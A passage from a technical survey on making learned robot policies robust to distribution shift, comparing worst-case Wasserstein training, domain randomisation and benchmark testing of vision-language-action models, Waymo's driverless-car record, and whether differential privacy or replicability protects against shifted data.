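In practice, a jump in the cost can make the algorithm fail even where the theory still holds. The cost is flat at 5 centimetres from the wall, so gradient ascent has no slope to follow and finds no collision. Designers can replace the jump with a ramp that rises from 0 at a clearance of 5 centimetres to 1 at the wall. The ramp is never lower than the true cost, and its Lipschitz constant is 0.2 per centimetre. The bound for ρ = 1 centimetre is therefore 0 + 1 × 0.2, or 20%, the same as with the jump, and training now has a slope near the wall. When the training runs pass at many different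 clearances, no single ramp matches all of them, and the bound becomes looser.

Another approach treats failures as a constraint instead of including them in the average. Kandel, Park and Moura (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Surrogate Optimal Control for High-Dimensional Systems*, use neural networks to predict whether a plan will break a safety limit. They collect the networks' errors on test data and draw a Wasserstein ball around the distribution of these errors. A plan is acceptable only if, for every distribution in the ball, it stays within the limit with at least a chosen probability. They applied the method to fast charging of a simulated lithium-ion battery in the cold, where breaking a limit can ruin the cell. For a drone, the designer would choose the highest acceptable probability of hitting the wall and look for the fastest route that does not exceed it.

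## The case for broad data, randomised simulation and testing

Wasserstein training protects a robot against every distribution within a chosen distance of the training distribution, including many that it will never meet. On a rival view, the effort is better spent preparing for the changes engineers expect. They usually know a good deal about how a kitchen differs from a laboratory, such as that the light changes, someone knocks the camera and the mugs have different shapes. They can cover these changes in training by collecting more varied demonstrations, randomising the simulator or starting from a large policy already trained on many robots and scenes, and then test the resulting policy.

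The case for randomised simulation is strongest when a simple physical change alters the data a lot. Turning a camera by ten degrees, for example, changes almost every pixel. A ball around the training images would need a very large radius to include the turned view, and would then also include many images that no camera could take. A graphics program can render the turned view directly. Training on varied conditions also need not make a policy cautious, because a policy that has lifted loads of many weights can learn to judge the weight from the first movement and adjust its grip. These methods do not require a smooth cost function or a known Lipschitz constant.

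### How domain randomisation works

Domain randomisation is a popular way to build variety into simulated training. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes the usual practice, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Engineers build a simulator of the robot and its task, and calibrate it against the physical system.
2. They choose the parameters to vary, such as friction, mass, colours or camera position, and a range or distribution for each.
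3. The simulator draws new values of these parameters for each training run.
4. Training lowers the average cost over all the runs, and the policy then goes onto the real robot, often with no further training.

If ξ stands for the list of parameters and p for the distribution the engineers chose, the objective is

minimise over θ the average E_{ξ∼p}[C_ξ(π_θ)].

DRO would minimise the worst case over a ball instead, and Ren and Majumdar compared the two methods directly on grasping.

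Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, showed that randomised simulation can work without realistic images. They trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. On real images it was accurate to 1.5 centimetres, enough for a robot to grasp objects in clutter. They reasoned that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world may look to the network like one more variation.

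The explanation works best for properties that should not affect what the robot does. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) splits a scene into relevant properties x, such as an object's position, and irrelevant ones e, such as its texture. If the correct answer depends only on x, averaging the training loss over random values of e pushes the network to ignore e. But the right grip depends on weight and friction. A policy that has no memory and cannot see a mug's weight must use the same grip for heavy and light mugs. Engineers therefore often use recurrent networks, which can remember how the object has moved.

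The method also depends on the ranges the designer chooses. Suppose training draws friction evenly from a wide range, but the real robot's friction always lies in one particular tenth of it. The real robot's failure rate can then be up to ten times the training average. In the extreme case, where all the training failures occur in that tenth, an average of 2% means a real rate of 20%. With three such parameters the factor is 1,000, so a 2% average doesn't rule out failure on every run. If the real friction lies outside the range, the training average sets no limit on the real failure rate.

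Researchers have tried to automate part of this choice. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020) describes one method that adjusts the parameter distributions step by step until the policy behaves similarly in simulation and on the real robot. Another method, automatic domain randomisation, gradually makes the simulated environments harder. Both methods still vary only the parameters built into the simulator.

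### Changing one thing at a time

The large pretrained policies that the rival view favours are mostly vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Developers usually start with a network trained on images and text, then train it on robot demonstrations. Many VLA models succeed more than 95% of the time on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks.

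Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested whether these scores hold when conditions change. They tested ten VLA models, changing one kind of condition at a time. They moved the outside camera up to twice as far away, shifted it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or turned it by 2 to 10 degrees. They started the arm in a different pose, reworded the instruction, changed the light and the surface textures, and blurred or distorted the images. In the layout tests, they added unfamiliar objects or moved the target. The table shows how many percentage points the models' success rates fell.

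| What changed | Average loss over ten models | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 62 | 19 to 91 |
| Arm's starting pose | 60 | 45 to 88 |
| Image noise | 40 | 10 to 70 |
| Object layout | 30 | 15 to 61 |
| Lighting | 30 | 6 to 72 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 14 to 50 |
| Background textures | 23 | 3 to 65 |

A 75-degree camera move is hard to accept as modest, though Fei and colleagues describe the perturbations that way. The losses from a different starting pose are more troubling, because every model lost at least 45 points and a real arm will often start in a new pose.

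Pretraining on varied data did not reliably prevent the losses. Fei and colleagues credit diverse training for the robustness of two related models, π₀ and π₀-fast. When the camera moved, π₀-fast lost only 19 points, the least of the ten models, but π₀ lost 78 points.

Newer models show much the same pattern. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that, across several benchmarks, large policies are usually more sensitive to camera viewpoint and starting positions than to lighting and background. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), one model's success rate fell by less than 2 percentage points when lighting, background or image noise changed, and not at all when instructions were reworded. It fell by 79 points, to 9.8%, when the camera moved. In *RoboLab* (2026), another simulated benchmark,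 policies succeeded 90 to 100% of the time under changes in shadows, colour temperature and light intensity (which varied by a factor of 500).

Camera placement explains part of the tolerance to lighting. Many robots carry a second camera on the wrist, close to the objects. When Fei and colleagues blacked out only the outside camera, three models still succeeded in 43%, 44% and 67% of runs. When they blacked out both cameras, success fell to nearly zero. But a policy that relies on its wrist camera is vulnerable when that camera moves. In the *RoboLab* tests, success often required the wrist camera to stay close to its normal position, while the outside camera could move more freely.

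A small loss can also mean that a policy ignores its input. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT, one of the most robust models, did about as well as before on one of the four groups of tasks. When they instead changed which object the instruction named, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. Their stability under rewording therefore came partly from ignoring the instruction.

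Tests of single changes also do not predict what happens when several occur together. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with no change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change each, and s₁₁ the rate with both. If the two changes acted independently, s₁₁ would equal s₁₀ · s₀₁ / s₀₀. For a policy that succeeds in 95% of normal runs, 80% with a new light and 60% with a new camera position, that is about 51%. Fei and colleagues tested pairs drawn from six kinds of change on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials per setting, and found that success rates under combined changes were consistently lower than independence would predict. A new kitchen changes many things at once, so good scores on separate tests overstate how well the robot will do there.

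### Whether more variety repairs the weakness

To test whether varied data would help, Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful runs under altered conditions and used them to further train a version of OpenVLA-OFT. The table gives success rates in per cent on the full benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks.

| What changed | Before varied training | After varied training |
|---|---|---|
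| Camera viewpoint | 55.6 | 92.8 |
| Arm's starting pose | 21.7 | 30.3 |
| Image noise | 78.6 | 89.3 |
| Object layout | 68.7 | 77.6 |
| Lighting | 92.7 | 94.9 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Background textures | 91.0 | 93.9 |

The camera result is the best evidence here for relying on broad data, randomised simulation and testing. Training on moved cameras removed most of the policy's severe weakness to camera movement, without any worst-case mathematics. The same training barely helped when the arm started in a new pose.

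Later policies that learn or represent movement differently have handled new starting poses better. *ΔWAM* (2026) introduces a training objective that gives extra weight to errors along directions that respond to the robot's actions. Its policy succeeded in 96.2% of runs with a new starting pose, but in only 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with a new layout. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes movements relative to a local frame that the policy infers from its observations, instead of in fixed world coordinates. That policy succeeded in 66.0% of runs with a new starting pose, 69.7% with a moved camera and 82.1% with a new layout. These models differ from Fei and colleagues' in many ways, so the scores don't isolate the effect of each idea. They do suggest that more data is not the only practical alternative to worst-case training, and that none of the policies here handles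 every kind of shift well.

The camera result is also limited because Fei and colleagues produced the varied training runs with the same automated system that produced the tests. The improvement shows that training on a kind of change helps with that kind of change, but not that the policy will cope with kinds absent from its training. Most later work on this benchmark avoids the overlap. *DIVA* (2026) describes the official protocol, under which a policy learns only from the standard demonstrations and then attempts each altered task once.

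*RoboPRO* (2026) tests transfer between kinds of change more directly. It alters instructions in four ways during training and in five different ways during testing. Ten variants of each test change for each of 80 tasks make 4,000 test instructions. The obstacles, target objects and furniture textures used in testing also come from pools not used in training. A high score on such a test is better evidence that a policy will handle unforeseen changes, though the designers still chose which kinds to hold back.

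### What a few real trials can establish

Simulated tests are fast enough to run thousands of times, but trials on a physical robot are slow. In a careful real-world test, *RoboSnap* (2026) keeps the instruction and target object fixed and makes one change at a time: moving the object 10 centimetres, adding cubes and fruit to the table, turning off the room light, laying a tablecloth, moving the camera, or starting the arm in another pose. At 20 trials per condition, these six changes and the unaltered setup take 140 runs for each policy and task.

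Twenty trials are enough to detect only large differences. If a policy succeeds 19 times out of 20 in the normal setup and 7 times out of 20 with a moved camera, it is clearly sensitive to camera position. But *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that success rates of 60% and 70% over 20 trials may differ only by chance. It also reports an audit of published LIBERO results in which many claimed improvements were not statistically significant.

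Even a perfect record leaves considerable doubt. Suppose a robot succeeds in all 20 of 20 independent trials. If its true success rate were p, the probability of this result would be p²⁰. The lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval is the value of p at which that probability is 2.5%:

p = 0.025^{1/20} = 0.832.

The trials therefore support a success rate of at least 83.2%. Supporting 99% would take 368 successes in a row, and supporting 99.9% would take about 3,700. The calculation assumes independent trials, but *Physical AI* notes that robot trials often share a setup, an operator or a long continuous session, which can make them less informative than the same number of independent ones.

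Statistical methods can help experimenters learn more from a small number of trials. A sequential test lets them stop comparing two policies as soon as the evidence is clear. *Physical AI* describes one for comparisons of 10 to 50 trials that needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier methods with the same error rates. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones to calculate a confidence interval for real performance.

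Simulation can help engineers estimate a policy's real success rate without assuming that the simulator is accurate. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 10,000 simulated environments. The engineers recreate 50 of these environments in the laboratory, where the policy's success rate is 6 percentage points lower than in the simulations of the same 50. Subtracting this difference gives a corrected estimate of 74%. The uncertainty in this estimate comes mainly from the 50 pairs, so the method saves the most real testing when real and simulated runs usually have the same outcome, and the simulator adds little when they rarely do.

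All these intervals describe the distribution the trials came from. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) bounds a policy's performance from a small number of trials in a new environment, and states that the bounds are valid for the environment that supplied the samples. Twenty successes in one kitchen support a claim about that kitchen or, if they were spread across 20 kitchens picked at random, about kitchens in general, but they don't support a claim about kitchens with a different kind of camera.

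To go further, the tester has to assume a limit on the shift. A limit of 0.1 in total variation, for example, lowers the supported success rate from 83.2% to 73.2%. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) derives such adjustments for bounds from simulated runs, and they hold for policies of any complexity. The calculation needs no Lipschitz constant, but the tester still has to choose the limit, which means choosing an ambiguity set, as a designer does in DRO.

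### The record of driverless cars

Driverless taxis are the largest public test of learned robots so far. Waymo, the leading operator, reports that through June 2026 its cars drove 271.3 million miles with no human driver and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (0.67 per million miles, against 3.77). In an independent check, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024.

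These miles are a far larger sample than any robotics laboratory could collect, but Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. It leaves out freeways, where the company began carrying passengers without a driver in November 2025. Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, reports that a Waymo engineering director said at the time that construction and police activity can be different on freeways.

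CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused its freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles after cars drove into freeway construction zones in the spring of 2026. It gradually resumed the rides from late July. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. According to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, the company said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and it also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

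Neither the low crash rate nor the freeway ban shows how well broad data works, because each could have several causes. Unlike human drivers, Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar, stay within mapped areas and have remote staff to help them. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, points out that the cars tend to use slower roads, and that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT whom Sataua interviewed, adds that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the recorded miles come from earlier versions. Public accounts of the freeway incidents don't establish whether the cars failed to recognise the closures, recognised them and planned badly, or had outdated maps. Without that information, nobody can tell whether more data or worst-case training would have prevented the incidents.

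### Shifts that nobody thought to test

Critics reply that testing covers only the shifts someone thought to test. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), an opinion piece, makes a similar point about driverless cars. A car can be safer than human drivers on average and still cause serious trouble when a police officer waves traffic through against the signal. Such situations are too rare to affect the average much, and a test course may not include them.

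The freeway incidents only partly fit this criticism. Waymo had foreseen that construction zones would be different, seen its cars fail in them and made changes, but the cars still drove into one. Either the changes were inadequate or Waymo didn't check them well enough, which is a different weakness of the test-and-fix approach.

Defenders of testing can answer that worst-case training is also limited by what its designers think to vary. A Wasserstein ball defined over mug widths doesn't cover camera movement, however large its radius, and if nobody thought of the camera, the certificate omits it without warning. A test programme can at least be extended, because each failure in use provides a new test and new training data, as the moved camera did for Fei and colleagues. Engineers can also test how a robot behaves when it doesn't know what to do. Streetsblog USA proposes that regulators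 require this of driverless cars, which would have to recognise an unfamiliar situation, take a safe default action and let authorised people intervene. A safe default is harder to find for a drone in mid-air than for a taxi, though even a taxi can block an ambulance by stopping.

The answer is convincing for kinds of change that nobody listed, but less convincing for amounts of change within a kind. Suppose a policy passes tests with the camera turned by 0, 15 and 30 degrees. Those results don't show what happens at 20 degrees, whereas a bound with a valid Lipschitz constant limits the cost at every angle in between. Testing at randomly drawn angles partly solves this problem, because it gives a confidence interval for the average success rate over the whole range. But it can still miss a narrow band of angles in which the robot always fails, and a robot whose camera is fixed at one of those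 angles would fail on every run.

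## Whether protection against a few changed records extends to a changed distribution

Tests cover only the shifts that engineers think of, so training that made policies insensitive to changes in general would be a valuable addition. Differentially private training limits how much a few bad demonstrations can affect a policy, whatever they contain. This guarantee extends to a new distribution, such as data from a new kitchen, if the new data is treated as a larger set of changed demonstrations. But the guarantee weakens so fast as that set grows that the noise needed to keep it useful is about as large as the shift itself.

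### Generalisation within one distribution

The best-established link between DP and performance on new data concerns overfitting. Let φ be any property of a policy in one environment that takes values between 0 and 1, such as whether the gripper drops the mug. Kulynych and colleagues prove that if training is (ε, δ)-differentially private, the average of φ over the training environments differs from its average over new environments by at most

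(e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

For δ = 0, this bound equals tanh(ε/2), which is about 0.05 at ε = 0.1. A gripper that drops 5% of its training mugs would then drop at most 10% of new ones, on average over datasets and training runs.

The formula also limits how far one changed record can move the distribution of trained policies, and the reason is in the proof. If we replace a training mug z with a fresh mug z′ and train again, z is no longer in the training set, so testing the new policy on z is like testing any policy on a new mug. DP limits how much this swap can change the distribution of trained policies, so it also limits the change in the average of φ on z.

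The proof works only because z and z′ come from the same distribution. If z′ came from another kitchen, the new dataset would no longer look like a sample from the original distribution, and testing on z would not measure performance on mugs like z′. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) makes the same assumption in proving a stronger theorem: if a sufficiently private procedure answers questions about a sample accurately, its answers are also accurate, with high probability, for the distribution the sample came from.

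The theorem can still help with a shift that engineers can simulate, because φ can be almost anything. Kulynych and colleagues list performance on distorted inputs as one example. For a robot, φ could be the failure of a policy after someone turns the camera by ten degrees. The failure rate on the training scenes, rendered with the turned camera, then predicts the failure rate on new scenes with the same turn. Private training makes this test trustworthy even on scenes that the policy has already trained on, but the test covers only shifts that engineers think to simulate.

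### Counting the records that a shift changes

DP's guarantee for an unforeseen shift follows from the definitions of DP and total variation. The derivation below is not a theorem from Kulynych and colleagues' paper. Let P be the distribution of mugs in the laboratory and Q the distribution in the kitchen, and let τ be the total variation distance between them. We can draw mugs in pairs, one from P and one from Q, so that the two mugs in a pair are identical with probability 1 − τ. Drawing n independent pairs gives a laboratory dataset and a kitchen dataset that differ in K records, where K is nτ on average.

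By group privacy, training at level ε with δ = 0 has level Kε for these two datasets. The distributions of the resulting policies therefore differ by at most tanh(Kε/2) in total variation. The curve of tanh flattens as its argument grows, so averaging over K gives at most the value at the average K:

TV(policies trained on P, policies trained on Q) ≤ tanh(nτε/2).

The table applies this to 10,000 training mugs and a shift of τ = 1%, which changes 100 records on average. The last column gives the scale of the noise that a private procedure would add to the average width of mugs between 6 and 12 centimetres wide.

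| ε | Limit on the gap between training and new mugs, same distribution | Limit on the difference between policies, 1% shift | Noise in the average width (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.9999 | 0.006 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.6 |

At ε = 0.1, which is usually considered strong privacy, the guarantee against overfitting is good but the guarantee against a 1% shift is worthless. The guarantee against the shift becomes useful at ε = 0.001, but the privacy noise then swamps the average width. A 1% shift could move that average by at most 0.06 centimetres, and the noise is ten times as large. The problem is worse for a neural network, which has to learn thousands of parameters from the same privacy budget.

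Collecting more data helps against a fixed number of bad demonstrations, but not against a shift that changes a fixed fraction of the records. Doubling n doubles the number of changed records, so ε has to halve to keep the same protection, and the noise in the average width, 6/(nε) centimetres, stays the same.

A better proof could not improve the bound much either. Suppose P contains no travel mugs, 1% of the mugs in Q are travel mugs, and a procedure publishes the number of travel mugs in its dataset. To satisfy DP, it adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, whose probability density falls exponentially on both sides of zero. At ε = 0.01, the outputs under P and Q differ by about 0.39 in total variation, close to the bound of 0.46. A particular training method may be much less sensitive to a shift than its ε implies, but that extra protection comes from some other property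 of the method.

Research on privacy attacks supports the same conclusion. In a distribution inference attack, someone examines a trained model to infer a general fact about its training data, such as the proportion of women. If two candidate distributions are equally likely and the resulting models differ by T in total variation, the best possible guess is right with probability (1 + T)/2. That is 73% for T = 0.46 and almost 100% for T = 0.9999. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (2022) cites earlier evaluations by Ateniese and colleagues, which suggest that private training is not an effective defence against these attacks and that the models still depended detectably on the distribution that produced their data.

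### When every record moves slightly

Ordinary DP protects least against the shift that robots meet most often, in which every environment differs slightly from those in training. If one supplier's mugs are all 80 millimetres wide and another's are all 82, τ is 1 and every record changes. Even at ε = 0.001, the limit for 10,000 mugs is tanh(5), or about 0.9999.

Metric DP handles this case better because it takes account of how far each record moves. Suppose that training satisfies metric DP with the distance between two datasets defined as ε times the sum of the distances between their paired records. For mug widths, ε now has a unit, such as "per millimetre". Draw the pairs from the cheapest transport plan between P and Q instead of the plan that makes the most pairs identical. The average distance within a pair is then the Wasserstein distance W, and the sum over n pairs averages nW. The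 rest of the argument is unchanged and gives

TV(policies trained on P, policies trained on Q) ≤ tanh(εnW/2).

This inequality, also derived from the definitions, formally connects differential privacy to Wasserstein robustness. If the distance between any two different mugs is 1, W equals τ and the inequality reduces to the earlier one. With a physical distance, it limits how much the trained policy can change across all distributions in a Wasserstein ball of radius W.

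In practice, DP-SGD gives ordinary differential privacy rather than metric DP, because it limits every record's gradient to the same maximum length, whatever the record contains. A version for metric DP would require a bound on how fast the gradient changes as, for example, a mug gets wider, which means finding another Lipschitz constant for a neural network.

### From similar policies to similar costs

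A limit on the difference between policies is useful only if it limits the robot's cost in the kitchen. Write J_Q(P) for the expected cost in Q after training on data from P, and J_Q(Q) for the expected cost in Q after training by the same method on the same amount of data from Q. If the cost of a run always lies between 0 and b, then

J_Q(P) ≤ J_Q(Q) + b · TV(policies trained on P, policies trained on Q).

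The inequality holds because the expected cost in Q is a function of the policy with values between 0 and b, so its average can differ by at most b times the total variation distance. Everything after training counts as post-processing, so the inequality holds for runs of any length, any dynamics, and costs that jump from 0 to 1 in a collision.

More noise shrinks the second term of the inequality but usually raises the first, because a policy trained with heavy noise performs worse even when the distribution has not changed. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) describes the conflict between test accuracy and the noise required for rigorous privacy as unresolved. It also points out that most implementations shuffle the data into batches but report an ε calculated for random sampling, so published values of ε may not apply to the training that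 was actually done.

A small example illustrates both terms. A gripper's only setting is the expected mug width, and it succeeds only on mugs within 1.5 millimetres of that width. Training sets the expected width to the average of the n mugs in the data plus Laplace noise of scale s. This procedure satisfies metric DP with ε = 1/(ns) per millimetre, so the limit for a shift of W is tanh(W/(2s)), regardless of n. The table gives failure rates on 82-millimetre mugs.

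| Noise scale s (mm) | Trained on 82 mm mugs | Trained on 80 mm mugs | Difference (points) | Limit from metric DP (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 82% | 77 | 96 |
| 1 | 22% | 71% | 49 | 76 |
| 2 | 47% | 70% | 23 | 46 |
| 10 | 86% | 88% | 2 | 10 |

Noise lowers the failure rate of the gripper trained on the wrong mugs from 100% to about 70%. But the gap between the two grippers narrows mostly because noise makes the other one worse. Noise moves the setting at random, as often away from 82 millimetres as towards it. A gripper set to 81 millimetres would succeed on both kinds of mug, and training without noise on equal numbers of each would produce that setting.

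For small shifts in total variation, the distance alone gives a tighter limit than DP does. A 1% shift raises any fixed policy's failure rate by at most 1 point, and the best policy for P has an expected loss in Q at most 2τb higher than the best policy for Q. DP at ε = 0.001 allows an increase of 5 points, on top of any failures its noise already causes. With 10,000 mugs, the DP limit falls below 1 point only when ε is under about 0.0002, where the noise in the average width is 3 centimetres.

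The Lipschitz inequality plays the same role for small Wasserstein shifts if the cost function is smooth. When the cost function jumps and every environment moves a little, as in the gripper example, DP gives a finite limit and the Lipschitz inequality gives none. The table shows the tradeoff for using DP.

### Getting the same policy twice

Replicability requires more than similar distributions of policies. An algorithm is replicable if two runs on independent samples, with the same random seed, give exactly the same output with probability at least 1 − η. *Stability is Stable* (Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2023) shows that replicability and DP are closely related. For statistical problems with a finite set of possible outputs, it shows how to convert a private algorithm into a replicable one that needs roughly the square of the number of samples the private one uses, although the conversion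 can take an impractical amount of computation.

The standard definition of replicability requires both samples to come from the same distribution, so it does not cover a robot moved to a new kitchen. The versions for reinforcement learning keep this condition. *Replicability in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) draws both sets of samples from the same generator, and *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) describes two runs in the same Markov decision process, the formal model of a robot's states, transitions and rewards.

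Bun and colleagues do prove one result for two distributions. At total variation distance τ, with m records in each sample, the outputs agree with probability at least

(1 − τ)^{2m} · (1 − η).

(The printed lemma has η as the last factor, which does not fit the paper's definition.) The first factor is the probability that all 2m records come from the part the two distributions share. For m = 10,000, it is about 10⁻⁸⁷ when τ is 1%, and it reaches 0.98 only when τ is one in a million, because then neither sample is likely to contain a record from the part that changed.

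Bun and colleagues note that the lemma may be loose for particular algorithms, and it is loose for rounding. Many replicable algorithms round their result to a grid whose position depends on the random seed. If the grid has cells 10 millimetres wide, averages of 80 and 82 millimetres land in the same cell for 80% of seeds, even if the two datasets have no record in common. But rounding adds an error of up to 5 millimetres, which is too much for a gripper with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. Like Laplace noise, rounding hides the shift by making the average less precise.

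### Associations that many records share

DP also removes what a policy has learned from a few records, whereas a shift can break a pattern that nearly all the records share. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) discusses a well-known medical case in which a model trained on hospital patients learned that people with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The hospital had been sending them straight to intensive care, which kept them alive. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have sent home some of the patients at greatest risk.

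Private training would do little to prevent this mistake. The association appears across many asthma patients, so removing any one of them hardly changes it. Similarly, if every training video shows mugs on a blue mat, a robot policy may learn to find mugs by the edge of the mat. Because every record supports this habit, DP removes it only when the noise is strong enough to also erase most of what the policy has learned about mugs.

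Subbaswamy and colleagues' remedy is to draw a causal graph of how the data arise, mark the relationships that may change, such as the admission policy, and build a predictor that doesn't use them. Unlike DP, this method requires knowledge of the particular shift. In their experiments, predictors that ignored the changeable relationships did better in the worst environments, but predictors that used them could do better on average.

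### What the experiments with classifiers found

The favourable evidence comes mainly from shifts in the mix of known groups. Kulynych and colleagues trained image classifiers on photographs of celebrities, in which blond men are rare. With ordinary training, accuracy on blond men was much lower on test photographs than on training ones, and sampling blond men more often during training had little effect. With DP-SGD, the gap was small and the extra sampling worked as intended. As the theory predicts, the gap for the worst-performing group also grew as privacy weakened.

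They then measured accuracy on the worst group in five datasets of faces, wildlife photographs, online comments and sentence pairs. This tests a form of distribution shift, because no mixture of the groups can have lower accuracy than the worst group alone. The last column shows results with gradient noise but no clipping, which carries no DP guarantee.

| Dataset | Ordinary sampling | Rare groups sampled more | Same, with DP | Same, with noise only |
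|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 73.0 | 82.4 | 86.0 | 84.9 |
| UTKFace | 86.3 | 85.8 | 82.5 | 85.5 |
| iNaturalist | 41.8 | 70.6 | 51.4 | 71.0 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 64.3 | 70.4 | 71.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 70.4 | 72.3 | 70.8 |

Adding DP to the extra sampling improved results on three datasets and worsened them on two, badly on iNaturalist. Kulynych and colleagues attribute a similar loss elsewhere in their experiments to the very small size of the rarest group, since sampling a few records very often uses up their privacy budget. The guarantee itself can explain little of the gain. In their related tests on CelebA, ε ranged from 2 to 12, and at those values the guarantee's limit on the gap is 76 points or more. Noise without any guarantee did about as well overall, which suggests that the benefit comes from discouraging overfitting in general. The engineers also had to label the groups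 beforehand, so the method is a way to prepare for expected shifts.

Adversarial training tends to overfit to the perturbed images it trains on, and the same gradient noise reduced this overfitting. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the noise cut the gap between training and test accuracy on perturbed images from about 30 percentage points to under 10. A small amount of noise also raised test accuracy, but larger amounts lowered it.

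*Improving Robustness to Distribution Shift with Methods from Differential Privacy*, a workshop poster by Hulkund, tested two other kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change while the right answer for each input stays the same. In label shift, some answers become more common while the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. Private models had a consistently smaller gap between training and test performance under both, but their test performance was higher only under label shift. A model can have a small gap and still perform badly, as a gripper that never moves would, because it fails in both training and testing.

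More privacy can sometimes widen even the gap between training and new data. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) studies training spread over many participants, as when robots in different households send updates to one server. Some participants may send arbitrary, malicious updates, and the server combines all the updates with a rule designed to resist them. Each honest participant adds noise for privacy. Extra noise reduces the gap when privacy is strong but widens it when privacy is weak, because noisy honest updates make it harder for the server's rule to resist the malicious ones. This widening disappears if nobody is malicious, and the result concerns new data from the participants' own distributions. It doesn't contradict the general DP theorem, whose limit on the gap is too loose at weak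 privacy to rule out the widening.

The most direct test of DP under a real shift found no significant correlation between privacy and robustness. In *Chasing Your Long Tails*, Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020) used records of 21,877 intensive-care stays from a hospital that changed its record-keeping software after 2008. They trained models on past years with three levels of privacy and tested them on later years. Performance fell when the software changed, at every level of privacy and for every task, except that highly private models were steadier at predicting deaths.

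Accuracy also fell. The table shows the probability that a model ranks a patient who had the outcome above one who did not, averaged over the shifted test years, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Prediction | Model | Without privacy | With high privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.60 (ε = 3.5) |
| Death in intensive care | Recurrent network | 0.79 | 0.53 (ε = 2.7) |
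| Stay longer than three days | Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.60 (ε = 3.5) |
| Need for blood-pressure drugs | Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.77 (ε = 0.9) |
| Need for blood-pressure drugs | Convolutional network | 0.88 | 0.68 (ε = 0.7) |

Privacy reduced performance most in predicting deaths, which was also the only task where it seemed to bring stability. But a model that scores 0.53 has little room to get worse when the data change. Suriyakumar and colleagues traced the loss to rare cases. The records of patients who died helped most in predicting deaths without privacy, but once privacy was added, the records of the far more numerous survivors helped most.

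Suriyakumar and colleagues had expected robustness partly because of *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (2019), but that theory covers new data from the same distribution. At ε = 3.5, the limit on the effect of a single changed record is already 0.94, and new software can change every record. The hospital results are evidence against expecting DP-SGD, as engineers normally use it, to produce robustness as a side effect. They don't refute the mathematics of DP, which gives no guarantee against such a shift at these settings. Suriyakumar and colleagues also caution that the loss of accuracy was too severe to settle the effect on robustness.

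The evidence from language models is more favourable. *LLM-CEG* (2026) fine-tuned a small pretrained model on only 300 short sentences from patient records. The model's perplexity on general text, a measure of prediction error, was 180 after ordinary training and between 119 and 122 after private training. Ordinary training had overwritten general abilities that the noise in private training helped to preserve. Private training might likewise preserve the general abilities of a large pretrained robot policy when a household adapts it with a handful of demonstrations, though smaller updates or fewer training steps might work just as well.

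None of these experiments involves a robot. Unlike a classifier's mistake, a robot's mistake changes what it observes next, so the results, whether favorable or not, may not apply to robots. Liu and colleagues and Rio and colleagues did train private control policies, but both groups measured performance in the environments that had supplied the data, so they didn't test a changed distribution. A fair test would train grasping policies at several levels of ε and compare each with a non-private policy that fails equally often on the training mugs, for example one whose training stopped early. If the private policy then failed less often on mugs from another kitchen, the improvement could not be explained by the private policy doing poorly on both sets of mugs.

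## Whether the distributions in a Wasserstein ball are realistic

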